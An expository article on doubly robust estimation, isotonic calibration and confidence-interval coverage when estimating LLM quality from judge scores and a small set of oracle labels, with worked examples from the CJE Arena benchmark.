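# Doubly robust estimation, cross-fitting and calibration-aware confidence intervals in LLM evaluation

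## Estimating a model's quality from judge scores and a few trusted labels

Doubly robust estimation with cross-fitting is a statistical method that combines many cheap measurements, which may be wrong, with a few expensive ones that the analyst trusts. It grew out of work on missing data and causal effects, and since 2025 several groups have applied it to evaluating large language models (LLMs). The cheap measurement comes from an LLM judge, a model that reads another model's response and returns a score. The expensive one might be a physician's rating, the result of a software test or the score of a much stronger model. An evaluator can usually afford judge scores for every response but trusted labels for only perhaps one in twenty. The goal is to use both to estimate the average quality of the system under test, with an accurate margin of error.

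*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg, 2025) assembles a procedure, CJE, for estimating a model's quality from judge scores and a few trusted labels, and tests it on several thousand chatbot prompts. Later citations of the paper list Manjari Narayan as a co-author.

### Policies, scores and labels

Evaluators usually compare models together with their system prompts and sampling settings. Researchers call each such fixed configuration a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Changing one sentence of the system prompt therefore creates a new policy.

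A policy $\pi$ receives a prompt $X$ and produces a response $A$. The judge turns the pair into a number $S$, the *judge score*, and does so for every response. The *oracle label* $Y$ is the expensive measurement of the same response, the one the evaluator has decided to treat as the truth. (The word "oracle" records that decision and nothing more.) An indicator $L$ equals 1 for a response that has an oracle label and 0 for one that does not, and the responses with $L=1$ form the *labelled slice*. The quantity of interest is the *policy value*,

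$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(\pi)],$$

where $Y(\pi)$ is the label that the policy's response to a random prompt would receive. The average runs over a population of prompts, not just over the prompts in the test set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) is careful about this in its case study of MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark: an interval computed there extends beyond the particular questions only if one can regard them as a representative sample of some larger population.

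$S$ and $Y$ may not agree, even when both run from 0 to 1. For example, a judge score of 0.85 may go with an average label of 0.75. A calibration map, a function learned on the labelled slice to predict $Y$ from $S$, can correct for this. Without one, the average of $S$ estimates the policy value accurately only if the judge's errors cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set up the same problem for yes/no labels and observed that evaluations typically report the raw judge average without a confidence interval.

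How the evaluator chooses which responses to label matters at least as much as how many are labelled. If the choice is random, labelled and unlabelled responses differ only by chance. Hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings may differ systematically from the rest, and according to the documentation of the *CJE* software package, they can reverse a comparison between two policies without any visible sign of error. The package's recommended minimum is 20 random labels for each policy compared. The package assumes that the labels are random and that the judge and its scoring instructions stay fixed throughout, but it cannot check either assumption.

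### Bias, variance and coverage

Suppose an evaluator labels 400 responses from one policy, and the labels average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A different draw of 400 prompts would have given a slightly different average. The *standard error* measures how much such averages vary from draw to draw. For a simple average, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here $0.20/\sqrt{400} = 0.01$. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0.73 to 0.77. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many labels.

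*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the truth when one imagines repeating the whole study many times. A 95% interval ought to have 95% coverage, and a share below that is *undercoverage*. But the calculation above gives 95% only if the averages scatter around the right number. *Variance* describes the scatter, while *bias* is the distance between the centre of the scatter and the truth, and the standard error reflects variance alone. If the bias amounts to $b$ standard errors, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of

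$$\Phi(1.96 - b) - \Phi(-1.96 - b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A bias of one standard error brings coverage down to 83%. At two standard errors it is 48%, and at four it is 2%.

More data makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows but the bias does not. As a result, $b$ increases with the square root of the sample size, and a larger study gives a narrower interval around the same biased estimate.

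### Fresh responses, logged responses, or both

The estimation problem depends on which responses the evaluator has. It is easiest when the evaluator can run the new policy to generate fresh responses to the test prompts and have the judge score all of them. Only $Y$ is then missing, on the rows where $L=0$, so this is a missing-label problem. It is solvable under two conditions. Among responses that look alike in the observed data, those with labels must not be systematically better or worse than those without, and every kind of response must have had some chance of being labelled. Choosing which responses to label at random satisfies both conditions.

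Estimation is harder when the evaluator cannot run the new policy and has only responses from an earlier *logging policy*. The evaluator then has to reweight the logged responses, giving more weight to those that the new policy is more likely to produce than the logging policy was. Each response's importance weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Reweighting fails if the new policy's typical responses rarely appear in the log, and collecting more labels does not fix this.

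An evaluator with both fresh and logged responses can predict the policy value from the fresh ones, then correct that prediction using weighted prediction errors on the logged ones.

The standard theory of off-policy evaluation, the field that studies reweighting, assumes that nobody can run the new policy. Landesberg points out that with language models you usually can, because generating text is cheap, while grading it is expensive. Missing labels are therefore the usual problem in LLM evaluation. The *CJE* package now works only on responses generated by each policy itself, and its documentation refers anyone who needs to reweight logs to a frozen older version.

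Evaluators often learn one calibration map from a single policy's labels and reuse it for several others, which can cause problems even with fresh responses. A policy with no labels of its own has $L=0$ on every row, and randomly labelling another policy's responses cannot protect its estimate. The estimate then needs *transport*, the condition that the borrowed map has zero average error on the new policy's responses.

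### The Arena benchmark

Landesberg's main experiment uses prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. Landesberg randomly drew 5,000 opening messages in English and dropped 39 for which the response probabilities were missing or unreliable, leaving 4,961. Five policies answered each one.

| Policy | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base (the logging policy) | Llama 3.3 70B | Standard helpful-assistant prompt |
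| Clone | Llama 3.3 70B | Same as base, with a different random seed |
| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B | Same as base |
| Parallel universe | Llama 3.3 70B | Asks the model to imagine several responses and give the one that would most improve the user's life |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B | Tells the model to confuse and mislead the user |

The judge was gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the oracle was GPT-5. Both received the same instruction to rate each response from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and Landesberg rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored all of the roughly 25,000 responses, so the experimenter could hide most of its labels from each estimator and still know the right answer. The full set of labels cost about 55 dollars, roughly 16 times the 3.50 dollars for the judge scores. That saving is too small to justify a statistical method,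 so the benchmark is best seen as a trial run for cases with a more expensive oracle, such as a panel of physicians.

The experiment ran every combination of 13 estimators, five label fractions (5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%), five sample sizes from 500 prompts up to the full set, and 50 random seeds, for a total of 16,250 runs.

This benchmark treats GPT-5's scores as the truth, and the *CJE* documentation calls the experiment "a model-reference study, not human validation". It is hard to say exactly how far GPT-5 departs from human judgement on such prompts. Arena, the organisation behind the site, reports that a reward model trained on its users' votes predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than frontier LLM judges, including GPT-5. Although Arena developed that reward model itself, the figure is some reason not to read a GPT-5 score as a human verdict. The judge and oracle may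 also share errors, because they come from the same company and worked from identical instructions. If both reward the same irrelevant feature of a response, the benchmark counts this as agreement. A human oracle might well expose larger discrepancies.

GPT-5 also ran at a temperature of 1, so scoring the same response again could have produced a different score. The size of this noise is unknown because Landesberg did not score any response more than once.

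The accuracy and coverage figures leave out the unhelpful policy, because a calibration map learned on the base policy overrates the unhelpful policy's responses by about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale. The published coverage therefore describes only the four policies for which transport roughly holds. The ranking figures do include the unhelpful policy, which raises them because four of the ten possible pairs of policies contain it and those pairs are easy to rank. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample of the Arena data and compared base and unhelpful responses to the same 20 prompts. The judge's scores differed on 18 of them, always in the correct direction. Between base and clone, which differ only by random seed, the judge gave identical scores on 12 of 14 prompts.

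### Zero coverage from raw judge scores

The simplest of the 13 estimators averages the raw judge scores and puts an ordinary 95% interval around the result. Those intervals contained the truth in none of the 50 seeds. The raw average had a typical error of 0.083 but an average standard error of only about 0.004, so the intervals extended less than 0.01 to either side of the estimate, about a tenth of the typical error. Here $b$, as defined above, is about 21.

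The public sample shows where the error comes from. Sood found 480 base-policy responses with both a judge score and an oracle label. The judge scores averaged 0.840, with a standard deviation of 0.132, and the oracle labels averaged 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.227. The interval from the judge scores runs from 0.828 to 0.852, and the interval from the oracle labels runs from 0.734 to 0.774, so the two do not overlap. The judge scores also varied little, and 61% of them were exactly 0.85. Because the standard error depends on the spread of the scores, a judge that gives nearly every response the same score produces a narrow interval and looks precise.

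With yes/no labels one can write the bias down exactly. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good responses, $q_1$ the probability that the judge passes a good response and $q_0$ the probability that it fails a bad one. The judge passes a share $\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ of all responses, and subtracting $\theta$ gives the bias,

$$(1 - q_0) + \theta\,(q_0 + q_1 - 2).$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time on both good and bad responses will, on average, rate 68% of a policy's responses as good when the true rate is 80%, and 32% when the true rate is 20%. At a true rate of 50%, its two kinds of error cancel. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated judges that were equally accurate on good and bad responses. Confidence intervals from the raw average generally had severe undercoverage, but their coverage was close to the nominal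 level at a true rate of 50%, where the bias vanishes even though the judge is no more accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that graded and continuous scores have analogous problems, though its corrections apply only to yes/no verdicts.

The abstract of the CJE paper reports 0% coverage for raw-score intervals and about 95% for the repaired intervals. Accounting for uncertainty in the calibration map can't explain the whole difference, because the raw-score intervals use no such map. They fail because the scores are biased, and the remedy is to calibrate the scores. Treating a learned map as if it were exactly known is a different mistake. It also causes undercoverage, but does so by understating the variance of an estimate whose bias is already mostly gone.

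Raw judge scores can still be useful for ranking policies even when their confidence intervals have zero coverage. In the same benchmark, they ordered 90.9% of policy pairs correctly. If a judge overrates every policy by about the same amount, most differences between policies are still right even though every level is too high. The raw scores may therefore be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two prompts is better. They are less suitable when the level itself matters or when the judge overrates one policy more than another.

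The bias can also be much larger than in the Arena data. The *CJE* documentation reports a test on 29,511 records from HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded by physicians. Compared with the strict majority of physicians, gpt-4o-mini was overconfident as a judge by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. According to an earlier release page for the package, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the two judges differed by up to 73 points on some categories of criteria.

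An evaluator could ignore the judge and average only the labelled slice. With 250 random labels (5% of 5,000), that estimate is unbiased. But given the spread Sood found in the oracle labels, its interval would be ±0.028, which is several times wider than the raw-score interval and too wide to distinguish two policies whose true values differ by 0.02.

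## Turning judge scores into predicted labels

The ideal calibration map is the conditional expectation

$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s],$$

which is the average label among all responses that the judge scores $s$. The individual labels behind that average may range widely, so $f$ can be a poor guide to any single response. But the evaluator wants the average over all responses, and for that purpose the ideal map is exact: $\mathbb{E}[f(S)] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, by the law of iterated expectations.

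In practice the evaluator has to estimate $f$ from the labelled slice. If $\hat f$ is the estimate, the *plug-in estimator* is the average of its predictions over all $n$ scored responses,

$$\hat V_{\text{plug-in}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f(S_i).$$

Landesberg calls this the Direct method. It has no safeguard against a bad map, so if the predictions are too high on average, the estimate will be too. $\hat f$ also has sampling error because it is estimated from a limited number of labels.

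### The surrogate index

CJE takes this idea from economics, where the outcome of interest often takes years to observe. A job-training programme may aim to raise lifetime earnings, for example, but its evaluators can observe only the first year or two. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs two datasets. One records who received the programme and their short-term outcomes. The other records both short-term and long-term outcomes, but not who received the programme. The researcher fits the prediction model on the second dataset, applies it to everyone in the first, and compares the average predictions for people with and without the programme.

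In the published version of the paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of follow-up. They set aside the long-term outcomes from one site, Riverside, and learned the prediction from three others. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

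In LLM evaluation, the judge score takes the place of the short-term outcomes and the oracle label takes the place of the long-term one. The analogy is imperfect because early employment may help cause later employment, whereas a judge score and an oracle label are two measurements of the same response. The surrogate index relies on *surrogacy*, the assumption that once the short-term outcomes are known, whether a person received the programme tells you nothing more about the long-term outcome. The main danger in both settings is that this assumption fails. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. The prediction may work for informative advertisements but fail for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. A policy that raises its judge score by padding its answers would cause the same failure.

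Landesberg relies only on transport, a weaker condition than surrogacy. An evaluator can check transport by collecting some labels for each policy.

Many companies use cruder methods than a fitted index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, reports that people also use the term "surrogate index" for any function of short-run effects that they interpret as a long-run effect. The simplest is an "autosurrogate", which takes the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on that metric. Reporting the raw average of judge scores as an estimate of the average label is much the same.

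### Isotonic regression on eight labels

*Isotonic regression* fits the map from scores to labels by assuming only that a higher score never goes with a lower expected label. It fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest sum of squared errors on the labelled slice. Fitting a straight line would assume a linear relation, which there is rarely a good reason to expect. Landesberg favours isotonic regression partly because it uses a small number of labels efficiently.

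The *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* computes the fit. It sorts the responses by judge score and goes through their labels from the lowest score to the highest. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If that average is now lower than the value before it, the algorithm pools again, and so on until nothing decreases. Here it is on eight invented responses:

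| Judge score | Oracle label | After two poolings | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first violation is the drop from 0.50 to 0.40, so the algorithm replaces both labels with their average, 0.45. It then replaces 0.80 and 0.70 with 0.75. The next label, 0.60, is below 0.75, so the algorithm averages all three original labels (0.80, 0.70 and 0.60) and replaces each with 0.70. This is above the 0.60 before them and below the 0.90 after them, so no violations remain and the algorithm stops.

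The eight labels and the eight final predictions both add up to 4.80, so both average 0.60, while the raw judge scores average about 0.72. Isotonic regression always preserves the mean label of the slice it was fitted to, because the algorithm only replaces groups of labels with their average, which leaves each group's total unchanged.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 further responses from the same policy, giving 0.55 to 100 of them, 0.70 to 300 and 0.85 to 600. The raw average is 0.775, and the plug-in estimate is $0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.645$. Mean preservation does not guarantee that the plug-in estimate is right, because it applies only to the labelled slice.

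Pooling also narrows the spread of the values, which matters if the evaluator wants something other than an average. Two of the eight labels are at least 0.80, but only one of the predictions is, so counting predictions would halve the estimated share of very good responses. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit that compared LLM judges with ratings from workers, warns against using calibrated scores this way. To estimate the share of responses above a threshold, an evaluator should fit the map to a yes/no label for whether each response passes it.

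*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a related effect. Its three LLM judges gave lower scores on average than a panel of medical experts, so the study fitted isotonic maps to 300 diagnoses the panel had scored. The maps removed the average offset by construction, but they compressed the range of the judges' scores by raising them towards a fixed maximum of 5.

### Adding response length

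LLM judges often favour longer responses regardless of their quality. If a 100-word response and a 600-word response both score 0.85, but the judge gave the longer one extra credit for its length, the longer one's expected label is lower. A map that uses only the score predicts the same label for both, so it will overrate a policy that tends to write long responses.

CJE's recommended *two-stage* map uses the length as well:

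1. It fits a smooth function that predicts the label from the judge score and the response length. Landesberg uses splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces, with a penalty on large coefficients to keep them from bending too much.
2. It converts each value of that function into a rank between 0 and 1, relative to the labelled responses.
3. It runs isotonic regression of the labels on those ranks.

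The last step again gives the predictions the same mean as the labelled slice, whatever the first step did. Landesberg notes that a random forest or another flexible model could replace the splines. The final predictions never decrease as the rank rises, but they may decrease as the judge score rises, because the curve fitted in the first step can slope downward.

### What calibration gained in the benchmark

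On the Arena prompts, Landesberg compared raw scores with both kinds of map. The figures below are averages over all sample sizes and label fractions. Root-mean-square error measures the typical size of an estimate's error and gives large errors more weight.

| Plug-in estimate from | Policy pairs in the right order | Best policy identified | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
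| Map using the score | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.023 |
| Map using score and length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

Calibration improved the ranking of policies only slightly. The map that uses only the score ordered 0.9 percentage points more pairs correctly than the raw scores did, and adding length gained another 2.6 points. The small first gain is expected, because applying the same non-decreasing function to every policy's scores tends to preserve the policies' order. The four easy comparisons with the unhelpful policy make the gains look smaller. If every method got those four pairs right, accuracy on the other six was about 85% for the raw scores, 86% for the score-only map and 91% with length added.

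The levels of the estimates improved much more. Calibration on the score alone cut the root-mean-square error by 72%. Adding length improved the ranking but made the error reduction slightly smaller, at 69%, perhaps because a more flexible map is noisier when labels are few. On this evidence, an evaluator who cares mainly about levels has little reason to add length.

But the 72% is a comparison with raw scores, and it does not show that the judge contributed much. A map that ignores the judge and predicts the average label for every response also preserves the mean. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, isotonic calibration reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 for every judge configuration with nearly complete data, but a constant fitted to the same labels did about as well. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings. At that level, even a well-tuned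 linear correction can reduce the standard deviation of an estimate by only about 4% compared with using the labels alone. Sood found a correlation of 0.39 between judge and oracle in the public Arena sample, which by the same calculation would allow a reduction of about 8%.

The 13 estimators in the Arena benchmark do not include such a constant, so it is hard to tell how much of the 72% came from the judge. Landesberg's second experiment allows a rough check. It used 257 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, with unit tests as the oracle and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The calibration labels came from a base policy with a pass rate of 87.4%, and the errors below are for two other policies, with pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%. Raw scores had an error of 0.048. Calibration reduced it to 0.039 with 49 labels, 0.033 with 97 and 0.019 with 244.

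At that pass rate, the standard error of an average is about 0.034 for 97 pass/fail labels and about 0.021 for 244. Assigning the base policy's average to both other policies would therefore have been about as accurate as calibrating the judge. However, a constant can't rank policies because it gives them all the same value. It also becomes inaccurate when their true values differ, so in that case the judge's scores have to be informative.

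### Where the map breaks

**Scores outside the labelled range.** In the worked example, the lowest labelled score is 0.40, with a prediction of 0.30. A new response with a score of 0.10 would also get 0.30, because isotonic regression extends its end values even where there is no data to support them. Landesberg recommends measuring the share of new responses that fall outside the labelled range, and not reporting a policy value if that share exceeds 5% and the map is flat at its ends. With labels between 0 and 1, a 5% share can bias the average by at most 0.05, so this limit is loose for anyone trying to detect differences of 0.02.

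Regions with only a few labels can be nearly as bad. In the MBPP experiment, 31% of the responses from a deliberately unhelpful policy scored below the base policy's 10th percentile, and the map's estimate for that policy was 0.28 too high.

**Few labels or few distinct scores.** In the worked example, the prediction at each end depends on a single label. If the top label had been 0.75 instead of 0.90, the prediction there would have been 0.75. A judge that uses only a few distinct scores creates a different problem, because a map based on the score alone must give responses with the same score the same prediction. In the public Arena sample, 61% of responses score exactly 0.85, so they would all get the same prediction.

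*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression memorised its calibration data when the combined scores of several judges took few distinct values. Its error on that data was tiny, but this gave no indication of its error on new data. The paper recommends smoother curves with few parameters. It suggests regularised beta calibration when at least 30% of the data is available for calibration, and otherwise Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve. These results concern probabilities for individual items, so they do not show that isotonic regression is worse for estimating an average. They are still a good reason not to judge a calibration map by how well it fits the labels used to fit it.

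The relation between judge scores and labels may not be monotone. Suppose the label at the top of the worked example were 0.50, perhaps because the judge gives its highest scores to flattery. The last four labels would then be 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, and the algorithm would pool them at 0.65. The slice average would still be exact, because predictions that are too low at a judge score of 0.80 would offset those that are too high at 0.95. But a policy that produced mostly flattery would get a predicted value near 0.65 when its true value was near 0.50. The two-stage map can avoid this error by bending downwards at high scores, if there are enough labels there to reveal the decline.

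### Calibrating win probabilities instead

If a judge's scores are poor measurements but still put responses in roughly the right order, one could calibrate comparisons instead of levels. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood replaces the policy value with a *win rate*, the probability that policy A's response to a random prompt has a higher oracle label than policy B's, with ties counting as half. The label for a pair, $Y_{AB}$, is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The judge's signal $Z$ can be a direct comparison of the two responses or the difference between their separate scores. The calibration map is then

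$$m(z) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{AB} \mid Z = z],$$

and the plug-in estimate of the win rate is the average of $\hat m(Z)$ over all prompts.

Sood suggests either isotonic regression or the logistic curve $m(z) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$. The logistic curve satisfies $m(-z) = 1 - m(z)$, so A's estimated win rate against B and B's against A always add up to 1. On the public Arena sample, Sood estimated $\beta$ at 4.26. With this value, a response that leads by 0.1 on the judge's scale has a 60% chance of being better, and a lead of 0.5 raises that to 89%.

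To test how well the judge orders responses, Sood formed every pair from the 480 labelled base-policy responses and excluded those with equal oracle labels, which left 111,400 pairs. When the judge's two scores differed, the better response had the higher score 73.6% of the time. But using the raw score as the predicted label was slightly worse than predicting the average label for every response. Sood concludes that LLM judges are better used as comparators than as "cardinal rulers".

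The evidence for this is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Each response appears in hundreds of pairs, so the pairs are far from independent, as Sood acknowledges. Nearly all of them also compare answers to different prompts, whereas a win rate compares answers to the same prompt. Sood had 49 same-prompt pairs. The judge gave tied scores in 23 and was right in 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 22 correct judgments came from comparisons with the unhelpful policy. In comparisons with the clone and parallel-universe policies, the judge was right in four of eight cases.

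A win rate also discards the size of each win. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons narrowly and loses the other 40% badly can have the higher win rate but the lower average label. Sood accepts this loss of information when the judge's scale is unreliable, but notes that win rates alone are not enough for decisions that depend on an absolute level, such as a safety threshold.

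## The doubly robust estimator

An evaluator with trusted labels can measure the calibration map's average error by comparing its predictions with the labels. The doubly robust estimator adds a weighted average of the differences, label minus prediction, to the plug-in estimate. It uses weights because the labelled responses may not be typical of the rest.

From here on, $Z$ stands for the judge score and any other features the map uses, such as response length. The ideal map is $m(Z) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]$, which is the earlier $f$ if the judge score is the only feature. A hat marks an estimate, so $\hat m$ is the map the evaluator has.

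### Prediction plus weighted residual

An evaluator could estimate the policy value from the labels alone, even if some kinds of response were more likely to get a label. If the evaluator labels one in five long responses, each labelled one represents five, so it should count five times. *Inverse probability weighting* does this by averaging $LY/e(Z)$ over all responses, where $e(Z)$ is the probability that a response with features $Z$ gets a label. But it doesn't use the judge's scores, and a few labels with large weights can make the estimate very noisy.

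The doubly robust estimator applies the same weights to the *residuals*, which are the labels minus the predictions:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(Z_i) + \frac{L_i}{\hat e(Z_i)}\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(Z_i)\bigr)\right].$$

An unlabelled response contributes only its prediction. A labelled response also contributes its residual, multiplied by a weight so that it represents similar responses without labels. If the predictions are good, the residuals are small and large weights add less variance. Statisticians also call this estimator *augmented inverse probability weighting*, or AIPW.

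### The bias is a product of two errors

Suppose $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ are fixed functions, perhaps because the evaluator learned them from separate data. Suppose also that labelled and unlabelled responses with the same $Z$ do not differ systematically. Among responses with a given $Z$, a share $e(Z)$ have labels, and those labels average $m(Z)$. The expression in square brackets therefore averages

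$$\hat m(Z) + \frac{e(Z)}{\hat e(Z)}\bigl(m(Z) - \hat m(Z)\bigr).$$

The right answer for these responses is $m(Z)$. Subtracting it and averaging over all values of $Z$ gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(\hat m(Z) - m(Z)\bigr)\left(1 - \frac{e(Z)}{\hat e(Z)}\right)\right].$$

The bias is the average of the map's error multiplied by the relative error of the labelling probability. If either error is zero everywhere, the bias is zero, which is why the estimator is called "doubly robust". When both errors are small, their product is even smaller, so a map error of 0.05 and a relative error of 10% in the labelling probability give a bias of 0.005.

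For example, suppose half of 1,000 responses are short and half are long. The evaluator labels 50 short ones and 100 long ones.

| | Short | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean label | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Map's prediction | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Labelling probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Corrected, using the right probabilities | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Corrected, assuming 0.15 for both | 0.60 | 0.767 | 0.683 |

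The plug-in estimate is 0.75, which is 0.05 too high because the map's predictions for long responses are too high. A simple average of the 150 labels is about 0.733, also too high, because long responses make up two thirds of the labelled slice. With the right probabilities, the correction for long responses is $(0.2/0.2)\times(0.8-0.9) = -0.1$, and the estimate is 0.70.

An evaluator who knew only that 15% of all responses had labels might assume a labeling probability of 0.15 for both lengths. The correction for long responses would be $(0.2/0.15)\times(-0.1) = -0.133$, which is too large in magnitude, and the estimate would be 0.683. But if the map had correctly predicted 0.6 and 0.8, the residuals would average zero for both lengths, and the estimate would be 0.70 with either set of probabilities.

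Using 0.15 for both is harmful here only because the map's error differs between short and long responses. If the map's scores were 0.1 too high for both, the correction would be too small for short responses and too large for long ones, but these errors would cancel and the estimate would still be 0.70.

Two wrong inputs can also do more damage than one. If the evaluator assumed a labelling probability of 0.05 for long responses, the formula would give their residuals four times the correct weight. The estimate would be 0.55, much further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.75. Kang and Schafer (2007) found that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

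### The form for logged responses

The second form applies when the labels belong to responses from a logging policy. Let $q(X,A)$ be the expected label of response $A$ to prompt $X$, and let $g(X)$ be the average of $q$ over the responses that the new policy would give to that prompt. The estimator is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat g(X_i) + \hat W_i\bigl(Y_i - \hat q(X_i,A_i)\bigr)\right],$$

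where $W$ is the importance weight. This assumes that every logged response has a label. If only some do, the evaluator must also divide each labelled residual by its labelling probability. In practice one can approximate $\hat g(X)$ by generating a fresh response or two from the new policy and averaging their predicted labels.

The bias follows from a property of the true weights: multiplying by $W$ turns an average over the logging policy's responses into an average over the new policy's. Therefore $V = \mathbb{E}[Wq]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \mathbb{E}[W\hat q]$, where the averages containing $W$ run over the logged data. The bias is

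$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[W\hat q + \hat W(q - \hat q) - Wq\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat W - W)(q - \hat q)\bigr].$$

The bias is again zero if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Accurate weights for whole texts are hard to obtain, so an evaluator who uses this form often depends heavily on the predictions.

Landesberg replaces the oracle label $Y$ in the residual with the calibrated judge score. In the Arena experiment, $\hat q$ is the same calibration map fitted with part of the data held out. Each residual is therefore the difference between two fits of the same curve, and no oracle label enters it directly. Even with perfect weights, the estimator would recover only the new policy's average calibrated score, which differs from the policy value if the map does not transport to that policy. Landesberg's theory avoids this problem by assuming that the judge score captures all the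 information in the prompt and response about the expected label.

Landesberg expected this estimator to beat the plug-in, but with response length in the map, it ordered 94.1% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for the plug-in. Landesberg attributes the result to poor overlap between the logged responses and those typical of the new policies. That is plausible, but the two fits are so similar that the residuals would be small even with good overlap. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the estimator would perform with oracle labels in the residual.

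### Origins in missing data

Horvitz and Thompson proposed inverse probability weighting for survey sampling in 1952. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, developed a general class of weighted estimators for studies in which some subjects lack some of the measurements. They showed that the best estimator in the class attains the lowest variance possible under the assumptions of the problem. In 1999, Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins showed that augmented estimators are doubly robust.

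Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, extended the method to studies that follow people over time and tested simpler cases by simulation. In one simulation, they generated 500 subjects with a true mean outcome of 1, hid some of the outcomes, and repeated this 1,000 times. They gave the doubly robust estimator right or wrong models of the outcome and of the probability of observing it.

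| Outcome model | Probability model | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.32 | 0.12 |

One correct model was enough to remove nearly all the bias, but the variance almost tripled when the outcome model was wrong. When both models were wrong, the estimator did about as badly as weighting alone, which had a bias of −0.31. Bang and Robins still recommend the doubly robust estimator for routine use because it gives the analyst "two chances" to get a nearly correct answer.

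In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) used the estimator to evaluate policies from logged data, with internet advertising and health care as examples. They credit the form they use to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues. Their bias formula is the same product of two errors, and it holds at any sample size if the analyst estimates the two nuisance functions on separate data.

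Dudík and colleagues also explained why weighting residuals helps. Both their estimator and plain importance weighting have a variance term that grows when the logging policy rarely takes the new policy's action. This term is proportional to the square of the expected reward in plain weighting, but to the square of the prediction error in the doubly robust estimator. If the expected reward is 0.8 and the prediction is off by 0.1, the term is 64 times smaller in the doubly robust estimator.

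To test this, they turned nine classification datasets into logs that recorded the result of only one randomly chosen option per case. Because they had set the selection probabilities themselves, both weighted methods were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had lower error. The direct method, which relied on a linear model of the rewards, had a much larger bias.

### Random labelling removes the bias

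In most medical studies nobody knows exactly why some outcomes are missing, so the analyst has to model the probabilities and may get them wrong. An LLM evaluator who draws the labelled slice at random is in a much better position. The course notes *Methods Based on Inverse Probability Weighting Under MAR* (2017) point out that the probability is known when outcomes are missing by design. (MAR stands for "missing at random".)

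When $\hat e = e$, the second factor in the bias formula is zero, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge gives random scores or prefers bad answers. Unbiasedness then does not depend on the calibration map being correct, so double robustness matters less than control over the labelling.

If every response has the same chance of getting a label, the estimator simplifies to the plug-in estimate plus a plain average of residuals. With $n_L$ labelled responses, this *augmented estimator* is

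$$\hat V_{\text{aug}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat m(Z_i) + \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i:\,L_i=1}\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(Z_i)\bigr).$$

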